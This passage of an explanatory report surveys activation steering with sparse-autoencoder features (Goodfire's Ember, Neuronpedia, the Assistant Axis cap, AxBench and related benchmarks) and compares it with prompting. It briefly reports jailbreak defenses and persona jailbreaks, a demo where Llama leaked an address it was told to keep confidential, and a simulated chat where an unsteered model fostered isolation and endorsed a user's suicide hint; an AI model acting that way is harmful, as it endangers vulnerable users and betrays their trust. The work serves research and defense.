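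The article gives data for only one use of steering, making replies shorter. Average length changed with steering strength, and Goodfire contrasted this gradual control with prompting, which it said often forces a binary choice. This understates what prompts can do, since a developer can ask for 50 words or 200. Average length also doesn't measure what the shorter replies left out.

The other uses are mostly proposals. A company with ten groups of customers could adjust features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. A customer service agent could offer a bigger discount when the model detects that the customer is angry. In "Conscious Llama", an example from the preview, several steered features made the model engage deeply with questions about consciousness. Goodfire wrote that the ordinary model does not do this, but did not compare the steered model with one prompted to do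 so.

The Ember announcement named three early partners: the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten and two organisations that test AI models, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire wrote that its partners were improving models' results on safety benchmarks by activating features, investigating how models handle personal information, and looking for new scientific knowledge in specialised models. Only the first of these uses clearly involves steering.

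Later accounts of the Rakuten project describe a detector, which uses a model's activations but does not change its behaviour. In Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that Rakuten used the technology to find private information in its users' queries before passing them on. The system had to work in English and Japanese and mark the exact tokens to remove, and its developers could not train it on real customer data. The work with Haize Labs is closer to steering, since it involved changing features to look for vulnerabilities.

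Goodfire also built its own demonstration of a jailbreak defense. When a feature pattern suggested a jailbreak, the program turned up a feature for refusing. Goodfire tested this on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak prompts, and said it drastically increased the model's robustness without affecting performance, speed or cost. The performance claim holds only if the detector rarely reacts to harmless requests. A test on jailbreak prompts alone cannot measure that, because a model that refused everything would pass it.

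In a live demo during his 2025 conference talk, *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire gave a Llama model his email address in Ember's chat window and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then gave him the address as soon as he asked. Bissell selected the word "confidential" in the chat, and the software listed related features, including one for discussions of sensitive and protected information. He raised that feature by about 60%, and the model refused to disclose the address in its new reply.

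The appeal for a developer is that the software suggested something to change, whereas rewriting a prompt is largely trial and error. But this was only one refusal, and Llama's replies vary between attempts, so the unsteered model might also have refused on a second try. Bissell did not show whether the steered model would still share non-confidential information.

In the same talk, Bissell asked the model what drinks go well with pizza. When a feature for beverages became active during the answer, the program inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola products, and the model did. Bissell thought it would otherwise have recommended cola in general, but he did not test this. The feature served only as a trigger for an ordinary prompt, which changed the model's behaviour.

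### What outsiders built

Goodfire does not appear to have published counts of visitors or a sample of their chats. The best outside evidence comes from people who used the API for their own projects, several of them at hackathons. Goodfire ran one of these hackathons, Reprogramming AI Models, with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. AISIG's page for a local gathering in Groningen, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, advertised up to $2,000 in prizes and listed McGrath among the experts. The participants worked independently, but the event encouraged them to find uses for the product.

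*Alignment does not need to be opaque* describes a project from this hackathon that used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct better at tic-tac-toe. A smaller network, the "Steerer", took the board as input and set the strength of 20 features related to the numbers 1 to 9, which stood for the squares. Llama then chose its move. The Steerer was trained over about 200,000 rounds, gaining 10 points when Llama played an optimal move and losing points for weak moves, illegal moves and unreadable answers.

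Llama then played 500 games with the Steerer and 500 without it. It always moved second, against a program that never loses, so the best possible result was a draw. It drew 64 games (12.8%) without steering and 96 (19.2%) with it, a statistically significant difference. If Llama made three illegal moves in a row, the software picked a random move for it. This happened slightly more often with steering, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

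The project shows that changing a few features can alter which move a model makes, but it is less clear whether this made Llama a better player. The Steerer received the board as input and learned which moves were good, so it could work out a good move itself and pass it to Llama. In the position shown in the post, square 7 was the only move that avoided a loss, and the Steerer strongly raised a feature for the number seven. Telling Llama "play 7" would have been a useful comparison. The post presents the method as transparent because every change has a label, but acknowledges that other features the Steerer changed in that position had no obvious connection with the board.

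The same developer also asked the 70B model for an example of reinforcement learning while steering a feature labelled "formal discussion of knowledge and expertise". The explanation was simpler at a setting of −0.4 and more formal at 0.4. This agrees with what Goodfire reported about changes of style, but it is one prompt chosen as an illustration.

Another hackathon project, *Gradient Anatomy's Hallucination Robustness in Medical Q&A*, looked for features associated with false answers to medical questions, aiming to reduce such answers. Its team found the approach promising but in need of substantial refinement before medical use. Other researchers built an interface for lay users on Ember and tried it with recruited participants.

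Some outside work used Goodfire's SAEs without steering. *AuditBench* (2026) tests ways of discovering hidden behaviours in language models. One of its tools discards features that seem to concern only syntax or other low-level details, then gives an AI agent a list of the remaining features active in the suspect model, with Goodfire's labels. This filter may remove some of the influential features that Claude had mislabelled as being about punctuation.

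### The withdrawal and later demos

In February 2026, Goodfire updated several of its posts with notices about the withdrawal of its demo interface and API, but it gave no reason in them.

Staff discussed the product's shortcomings that month but did not connect them to the withdrawal. Deng told Latent Space that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". Goodfire had then returned to research to find out how to improve it. This is a considerable concession, since in 2024 the company had recommended steering for cases where prompting falls short, and it is more credible because it comes from the vendor.

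Deng also said that when Goodfire trained simple classifiers to recognise things like hallucinations and harmful intent, those that used raw activations did better in many cases than those that used SAE features. She concluded that the features were not as clean and accurate as the company had expected. She still considered SAEs useful, and they had worked well on Rakuten's noisier data. Bissell pointed out that an SAE may not find a feature that matches the behaviour a developer wants to remove. Turning down a feature for hallucination might also make the model worse at creative writing.

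McGrath had a more basic objection. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that models often arrange related concepts in a shape. Numbers may lie along a helix, for example, and the days of the week roughly in a plane. An SAE feature covers only a small patch of the shape, such as numbers close to five. To change how a model handles days of the week, someone would have to find and adjust a separate feature for each day. McGrath wanted to identify the whole shape and change it as a unit. He and his colleagues also hoped to use interpretability during training to influence what a model learns.

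In 2025 Goodfire also released a public tool for steering image generation. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced the tool, called Paint With Ember. In his talk, Bissell painted a lion's face onto a canvas and added a feature for an opening mouth. The mouth opened wider as he increased the feature's strength. Goodfire has since retired this tool too. Labels cause less trouble with images because, as Deng noted, people can see what a feature represents.

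For the Latent Space interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, while it searched a large codebase for a bug. He strengthened a feature for Gen Z slang at several layers. Within seconds the model was calling the code "actually wild" in its reasoning and its output, and it could still use its software tools. Bissell took this to mean that only its demeanour had changed. The pirate experiment gives some reason for caution, since a fluent reply in the right style can contain many errors. The demo also did not compare how well the model found bugs with and without the slang. Bissell described the demo as hastily made and fragile.

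Bissell mentioned features for concision and for the choice of programming language as more practical examples. He also described research by Goodfire colleagues and others that relates steering to prompting with examples. The researchers could use steering experiments to predict how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt would need to jailbreak a model. If the two methods are as closely related as this suggests, steering may often produce behaviours that prompting can also produce, but with finer control over their strength.

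Deng had suggested using steering to turn a model into an expert legal reasoner, but one of the hosts doubted that this kind of steering could do that. Deng agreed that Goodfire did not want steering to be useful only for style. She said legal reasoning would take much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in learning algorithms.

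## How people use steering on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's steering tool has outlasted Golden Gate Claude and Goodfire's demos, and it lets users adjust more than either did. Johnny Lin started the site in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and for a while it was an online game where players described what each neuron responded to. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for interpretability researchers. Anyone can use the steering tool, but much of the surviving evidence of its use comes from researchers.

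### From a search to a steered reply

The user picks a model and then a feature. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the tool's documentation, describes a search box for feature labels and a way to enter a feature's number. Users can also enter a passage, which the site runs through a model to list the most active features. This helps when a label is missing or misleading. For example, someone looking for a sarcasm feature could paste in a sarcastic remark and see which features activate. Turning up one of those features may still not make the model sarcastic, and researchers have since measured this difference between what activates a feature and what steering with it does.

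Each chosen feature has a slider that can go below zero, and users can combine several features. They then send a message and compare the default and steered replies. Users can also start from presets, which come with saved examples.

Neuronpedia's advanced settings address some of the problems that Golden Gate Claude users ran into. The developer in the Pantsbuild chat, for instance, got three quite different replies to the same offer. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the difference between the steered and unsteered replies isn't due to chance. At higher temperatures, a user can keep the random seed to repeat a result, or change it to see how often the result occurs. Another setting controls whether steering also applies to the special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Goodfire suspected that many of the features behind a chatbot's style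 are active on those tokens, and Neuronpedia users can compare replies with the setting on and off.

There are three steering methods. The default adds a fixed amount, like the steering vectors described earlier. The second, Orthogonal Decomp, multiplies whatever the activation already contains along the vector. If v is the vector, scaled to length 1, and s is the strength, then

x′ = x − (x·v)v + s(x·v)v

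where x·v measures how far x extends along v. In the earlier toy example, the tax question had a bridge component of zero. Adding the bridge vector at strength 8 raises that component to 8, but multiplying zero by 8 leaves it at zero. If the text already mentions the bridge and the component is 6, a strength of 0 deletes it and a strength of 2 doubles it to 12. A strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the user also reports the method. The third method, Projection Cap, comes from the Assistant Axis research.

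Signed-in users can upload their own vectors, which they might compute from contrasting examples or take from a classifier trained on activations. Each uploaded vector gets a page like a feature's, and other people can steer with it.

Programs can use the same tool through an API, which returns both the default and steered outputs and accepts up to 240 steering requests an hour. At that rate, someone could repeat one conversation with 20 different seeds in five minutes. Issa Rice would have learned far more about the bridge game that way than from a single transcript. Neuronpedia's code is also open, and Lin reports that a few changes to the steering interface were enough to make a prototype for red-teaming, the practice of searching a model for harmful behaviour.

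### Lessons for beginners

The Gemma Scope demo requires no knowledge of this. Neuronpedia introduces it by saying that language models are "grown, not designed", which is why their inner workings are a mystery. It puts warnings and technical details behind separate buttons, and a link marked "Advanced Steering" leads to the full tool.

Hussein and colleagues place the demo at the end of their explainer, after a worked example that amplifies a feature for cats. Readers can press buttons to amplify other features. The explainer then directs them to the live model to try different features and strengths. They can use an interactive map of 16,384 Gemma features to check whether the SAE has a feature for a concept they care about. A large share of these features concern programming and code, which Hussein and colleagues think probably reflects the training data.

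The cats example simplifies one step by feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the model without the error term. Neuronpedia's tool instead adds the feature to the original activation. A beginner can ignore the difference, but anyone who implemented steering from the explainer alone might get worse text than Neuronpedia produces with the same feature.

Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, also uses Neuronpedia for teaching. Students use it in a course on the internals of neural networks, just before a lesson on steering. According to the course notes, they don't need to know how SAEs are trained.

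### The Assistant Axis demo

In the Assistant Axis demo, Neuronpedia offers visitors three prepared conversations, named Isolation, Sycophancy and Tax Fraud, and a free chat. Visitors don't choose a feature or a strength. A scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" shows where the ordinary and capped models fall.

The cap is really a floor. Let h be the activation, v the Assistant Axis at length 1, and τ the lowest value that the researchers allow. Lu and colleagues update the activation as follows:

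h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5. If the activation extends only 2 along the axis, the minimum is −3, and subtracting −3 times v raises the value to 5. If it extends 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing happens. The other methods would treat these two activations differently:

| Method | Value starts at 2 | Value starts at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector of strength 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Clamping at 5 | 5 | 5 |
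| Capping with a floor of 5 | 5 | 7 |

Turning a feature up, as Anthropic did with the bridge, is meant to change nearly every reply, whereas capping is meant to leave most replies unchanged. Anthropic calls capping a "light-touch intervention" and says it is used because constantly steering a model towards the Assistant could make the model less capable.

How much the cap changes a model's answers depends on where the floor is set. Lu and colleagues built the axis from ordinary and in-character answers, and set the floor at the 25th percentile of those answers' positions along it. They report that this is close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers. If so, many ordinary answers must fall slightly below the floor, and the cap changes them a little too. The cap also has to act on many layers at once to be useful, and the best setting for the Llama model covered 16 of its 80 layers.

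With the best settings, capping cut the number of harmful replies by nearly 60% across 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But without capping, the jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% cut. Chanin and colleagues suggested that visitors share the results of their attempts to break the capped model, but neither Neuronpedia nor Anthropic appears to have published a tally.

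The paper suggests which prompts are likely to show visitors the cap's effect. In simulated conversations, requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. The user's latest message mattered most. A visitor who asks both versions for a spreadsheet formula will probably get similar replies and might conclude that the cap does nothing.

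The prepared conversations show the difference more clearly because they lead the ordinary model to give harmful replies. In one from the paper, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. The ordinary model claimed a special bond with the user and, when the user hinted at suicide, endorsed the idea. The researchers replayed the same user messages to the capped model, which recognised the distress and encouraged the user to spend time with other people. Replaying the messages isolates the effect of the cap, but a real person might have reacted differently to the more careful replies. Lu and colleagues used language models to play the users, and they recommend a study with real people. The free chat has human users, but there is no record of who they are or what they tried.

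Visitors could also try languages other than English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the caps that Lu and colleagues had calibrated for another model, Qwen3-32B, with that model's default state in different languages. The English thresholds did not transfer. Where a language's default state lies below the English threshold, the cap would alter even normal answers in that language.

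### Traces of use

Neuronpedia does not appear to have published how many people visit the site, how many steer a model, or how many chats they share. No post title on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, includes such figures. In November 2026, its home page advertised over 50 million searchable features and vectors, and 1.3 million community explanations.

Even a count of steering requests would be hard to interpret, because one program can send thousands. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) ran the whole experiment for *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* through Neuronpedia's API. They drew 100 random combinations of feature, layer and strength for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on the opening lines of 40 novels, 50 sentences to paraphrase and several reasoning benchmarks. If they ran every combination on every novel and sentence, the three of them sent at least 9,000 requests.

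Suri and colleagues tested whether steering could stop the model from reciting text it had memorised. They measured how much of each novel's real opening appeared, in the right order, in the model's reply. Recitation dropped sharply at strengths beyond 50 in either direction, but they could not identify any particular feature as responsible. They inferred that any strong enough push interferes with recall. This suggests that steering disrupts the model generally more than it controls memorisation, and the other results fit this reading. The paraphrasing score fell from 59 without steering to 50 when they steered a late layer and 42 when they steered an early one.

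Some of the researchers' examples resemble what a casual user might try. They asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel while turning up various features. A Shakespeare feature produced mock-Elizabethan verse, a San Francisco feature moved the scene to a chilly morning in that city, and a cat feature led to remarks about the word "meow". These replies matched the feature labels, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate features that conspicuously affect style, so they don't show how often labels are right.

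Other researchers have used the site for a quick check. In an appendix, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) shows two features steered on Neuronpedia, one making the model answer in capital letters and the other in German. Both effects suit a quick check because they are easy to recognise. Demand from researchers also seems to have influenced what the site offers. In *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a November 2025 post, Neuronpedia announced support for the Llama model "by popular demand", in time for researchers to answer the reviewers of a major conference.

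Louapre wrote the most informative account of steering by hand. Before building the Eiffel Tower Llama, he found a feature for the tower on Neuronpedia and tried it on two prompts. When he asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it answer as if it were a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect beyond a possible hint of French food and culture, and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Strengths above 20 almost always led to gibberish. Anthropic had used strengths of five to ten times a feature's highest activity, which would have meant about 25 to 50 here, since this feature's highest recorded activity was 4.77.

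Louapre's account includes the settings that failed. The same steering strength was too high for one question and about right for another, so a strength that works in one chat may not work in the next. He concluded that he needed proper measurements to choose a strength.

The pages for uploaded vectors show a little of what users did. Neuronpedia's *dinosaurs* (2025) is a vector that the user jasoncbenn uploaded for a small Gemma model in April 2025. Its name, layer and default strength of 44 match the sample code in the documentation, so the user was probably following the tutorial. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Vector for Llama 3.3 70 Instruct* (2026) has two automatic labels that different users requested. One describes instructions and advice, and the other is "Support and self-care". Neither mentions an assistant's character, which the researchers built the vector to capture. The page gives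 only the vector for layer 40, but the paper's best cap covered layers 56 to 71, so steering with this vector in the general tool does not recreate the capped model.

Hobbyists also steer models with the public features that Neuronpedia hosts, though not always on its site. In *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, liamobuilds describes an April 2026 experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and one of Google's SAEs, but doesn't name the software. With a cooking feature turned up, the model explained love as a culinary mystery and invented a link to a recipe site. When asked to choose between living in Italy and South Africa, the unsteered model picked Italy for its history and landscapes, while the steered one picked South Africa for its food. A San Francisco feature had almost no effect. The blogger guessed that the concept is too broad for a single feature, but the post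 doesn't give steering strengths, so the strength may have been too low.

### What a shared link keeps

Most of what survives from Golden Gate Claude is screenshots and pasted text, which show what the model wrote but not the steering strength or what the unsteered model would have written. A Neuronpedia link opens the saved chat with its steering settings and both the steered and unsteered replies. Another person can check whether the unsteered model also mentioned San Francisco, then change the question or lower the strength and continue from there.

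A shared link doesn't include earlier attempts. If Louapre had shared only the chat in which the model replied as if it were a metal structure, readers would have seen an accurately labeled feature, a modest strength, a normal default reply and a convincing steered one. They would not have seen the gibberish at strength 11 or the business question on which strength 8 did almost nothing. The link also wouldn't show how many features a user had tried or how many times they had regenerated the reply.

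The site also changes over time. In November 2025 Neuronpedia updated many of its Gemma labels, including those for the three layers that Suri and colleagues had used, so their features may now have different descriptions. By January 2026 it had switched several models to new software, so the same seed may not reproduce an older reply word for word. To make a result easy to check later, a user would need to record the feature's number and label, the steering method, and the replies from several seeds.

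## Benchmarks and replications of steering with public features

A steered chat that someone shares may be the best of many attempts. Benchmarks avoid this problem by applying steering to a fixed set of requests and counting failures as well as successes. Researchers have run such tests on the features and tools the public used, or on close copies, and several also tried prompting the model to make the same change.

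### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months after the bridge demo, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a larger set of experiments on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, added each one at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the steered model's general knowledge with MMLU and its biomedical knowledge with PubMedQA. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features.

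*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of how these strengths change a reply. The model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a mostly female profession. At strength 12, it left out the nurse and discussed women in elementary teaching.

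This range may not be comparable with the strength used for the bridge, because the units may differ. In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation. The later study added a constant along each feature's direction and did not state the unit. If a strength of 5 means five times the maximum, the bridge setting would be far outside the safe range, but it could also mean something else.

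Within that range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model's answers follow stereotypes about age, disability, gender and six other categories. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, while accuracy stayed about the same. A neutrality feature reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

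Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, which a user would probably not expect. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on texts about age bias. Anthropic pointed out that users can't tell from a label whether more of the feature means more bias or less.

Steering changed answers to political questions more. Over the same range, a pro-life feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. The pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9. Someone who chose a feature by its label to change the model's answers on immigration would therefore have picked the weaker one.

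The appendix includes a small comparison of steering with prompting. The researchers wrote five prompts on each topic, from strongly in favour to strongly against. With the abortion prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%. The most extreme anti-abortion prompt did not have the largest effect. The model gave anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, but 68% when told that it opposed abortion in all circumstances. Prompting had side effects too, as the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% depending on the abortion prompt. Durmus concluded that neither steering nor prompting was clearly better.

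Multiple-choice questions are an easy test for steering in one respect, because a model that only picks an option has little opportunity to ramble or repeat itself. The 29 features were a tiny sample of the millions in the SAE. The researchers also applied steering to the user's question as well as the reply, which they thought might have made the results less precise.

### Auto Steer and a short instruction

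In January 2025, an independent researcher tested Goodfire's Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Auto Steer turns a description such as "be funny" into a set of feature changes. The test used ten goals, including "be professional" and "be technical", with 30 prompts for each. Twenty of the prompts were general requests, such as explaining how a computer works or writing a story about a cat. The other ten related to the goal, and half of those made it harder to achieve. For the prompting baseline, the researcher added the description to the end of the prompt. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the desired behaviour, where 3 meant no change.

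Prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on most goals in both models and left coherence unchanged, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining the two changed the behaviour most, with a gain of about 0.4 points, but lowered coherence, as Auto Steer alone did. When the goal was "be more creative" and the prompt asked for a story about a magical forest, the steered model got stuck repeating words like "ideas" and "creative". Auto Steer seems to have found features for text about creativity, which are of little use for writing creatively.

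The researcher also had Llama 3.3 70B search Goodfire's feature labels and choose three features and their strengths. On the larger model, these choices scored higher than Auto Steer's on both ratings. Auto Steer's weakness therefore came partly from the features or strengths it chose, and better choices could narrow the gap between steering and prompting.

This week-long project used arbitrarily chosen goals and one language model as judge, and Goodfire later updated its software. The judge did not check facts, so it could have missed errors like those in Goodfire's pirate experiment. But the baseline prompt was about as crude as possible, and a developer would write a more careful one, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of prompting.

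### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that also dates from January 2025, tested steering on a much larger scale. It uses Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope features that Neuronpedia hosts. The model answers ordinary requests while the steering method tries to work a given concept into the reply. A language model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether the concept appears, whether the reply follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

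score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and is zero if any rating is zero. Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe, for instance, would have earned full marks for the bridge. But if the judge had given it 0 for following the request, because it contained no pretzels, the whole reply would have scored 0.

The only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. Since every nonzero score is at least 1, a method that averages 0.2 must have scored 0 on at least 80% of its replies.

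*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reproduces AxBench's results for 500 concepts. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075, LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters) 0.602, and a simple contrast vector 0.322. SAE features scored lowest of these four methods, at 0.191, so at least four in five of their replies scored zero on at least one criterion.

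### Rebuilding the bridge demo

This result is hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which mentioned the bridge in most of its answers and was fluent enough for people to enjoy talking to it. Louapre built the Eiffel Tower Llama partly to investigate the discrepancy.

He searched Neuronpedia for features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 19 that clearly referred to the tower, across seven layers. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words in the input, and those in late layers tend to activate when the model is about to write particular words. He therefore looked in the middle layers, where he expected more abstract concepts. Layer 15 had only one clear candidate, feature 21576. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote its Neuronpedia label, "Eiffel Tower".

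Choosing a strength was harder. Louapre had found by hand that a strength could suit one question and ruin the answer to another, so he had the model answer 50 requests at each of many strengths and scored the replies on AxBench's three criteria. Weak steering had no effect. The tower began to appear over a narrow middle range, where fluency and relevance also fell abruptly. At higher strengths, the model wrote strings like "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was about half the usual length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded activity. Louapre could not explain how Anthropic had used far higher multiples of a feature's maximum without making its model incoherent.

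At the best steering strength, the average ratings were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency, which gives an arithmetic mean of 1.08. An unsteered model that answers perfectly and never mentions the tower would get 0, 2 and 2, for a mean of 1.33. Louapre used the harmonic mean because the arithmetic mean would have favored no steering.

He then ran 400 further requests and compared the steered model with an unsteered one instructed by system prompt to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every reply. The prompted model scored 1.67 overall and the steered one 0.44. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, so many replies mentioned the tower and many answered the question. But by the arithmetic above, at least 56% of its replies scored zero on at least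 one of these three criteria.

Louapre got more references to the tower by clamping the feature than by adding it, with no loss of fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective on Gemma. A lower temperature and a penalty for repeated words made the replies more fluent. He also used an automated search to set the strengths of eight tower features in four layers at once, but this helped only marginally, perhaps because the features duplicated one another. By the end, he estimated that about 20% of prompts got a zero on at least one criterion, but prompting the model still worked better than steering it.

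One likely reason is that steering changes the model in the same way for every request, whereas a prompted model can fit the reference to the request. Louapre noticed, though, that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction, a fault its high score doesn't reflect. His judge was also sometimes too literal, rejecting a mention of a large metal structure in Paris as a reference to the tower. He tested only one concept, so the result may not hold for others.

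### Choosing better features

Arad and colleagues thought AxBench had judged SAEs partly by the wrong features. They distinguished input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. In the Gemma models they studied, few features scored highly as both. Input features were most common in the early layers and output features in the late ones.

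Their test for an output feature takes one step of the model. They first work out which 20 tokens the feature's direction most directly promotes. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next word. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

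The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, the bracket is almost 1 for any token near the top, and the score is then close to the token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 that activates strongly on the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it did not produce the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

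On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE result to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it came from the filter. Their unfiltered features already scored 0.293 and 0.387, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, so at layer 31 most of the improvement came from something else in their setup. Prompting still scored about twice as high, at over 1.07 for both layers.

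In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels as well. AxBench had used labels written by language models and a single steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and seldom on others. After removing features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate strength for each feature.

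With labels from several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is true of some baselines but not of prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. This objection matters when judging whether a feature controls a concept, but less to a user who only wants a reply about baseball.

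The result also depends on how the features were selected. AxBench did not choose its features for how well they steered, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matched ones. Their method could help someone who wants a concept on the list, but not someone whose concept has no good SAE feature.

The best way to pick features is not yet clear. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference to Jørgensen and Hansen's results. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model judge each feature from descriptions of both the text that activates it and the effect of steering with it. On 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, this method did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no selection. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. A common practice, similar to Auto Steer's, is to take the features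 whose activity correlates best with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that this does not give the best steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen also read the replies to check what the scores meant. When they turned up an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. Another user wanted names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature turned up, the model suggested names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge still gave it full marks for following the instruction. The judge could also be too strict. When a steered model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, the judge found no trace of the concept "training". In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate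 some criteria more generously than the judge, which was a language model, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic presented its most interpretable features in detail. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined how well that paper's claims hold for other features. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia to access Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

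The basic result replicated. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model named a margarita without steering and coffee with the feature at a strength of 2. Steering also worked with more abstract features. One made the model write sadly about summer, and another made it fill an explanation of photosynthesis with "would" and "would have".

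Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", activated on the letters "coff" wherever they occurred. When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of using the word "coffin". A feature labelled as about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Demo users would have had trouble noticing the coffee feature's mismatch, because turning it up might well have produced text about coffee.

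When features had similar labels, the labels did not help in choosing between them. The researchers found over 150 features across the model with labels that mentioned coffee, including five in layer 18. For each of those five, they wrote ten terms that fit the label, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés, and checked which features responded. The features did not tend to respond most to their own terms, as they should have if the labels captured real differences. Three features in different layers had identical labels but steered the model differently.

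Changing the steering strength also had unexpected effects. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a tennis feature at strength 1 it named soccer, and it didn't name tennis until strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar had begun to break down by 8. Turning up a pigeon feature changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, which was still its answer at strength 10.

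Some of these oddities may be chance. The researchers fixed the random seed and showed one continuation for each setting. Any slight disturbance could have changed the model's answer from baseball to soccer, which is also a common answer. Repeating the prompt with many seeds would show whether the tennis feature made tennis more likely at a strength of 1, even though the model wrote soccer in this run. The coffin example is more convincing because the feature's activations and its steering effect both point to the letters "coff".

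Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings and do not estimate how common they are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a safety concern. They also criticise Anthropic's safe range of −5 to 5, because a feature that does nothing would pass an accuracy test. This is a fair point about the accuracy tests, but Anthropic also measured large changes in political answers within that range. The criticism applies better to individual features, like the immigration feature that barely changed the answers about immigration.

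### Why a label may not predict the effect of steering

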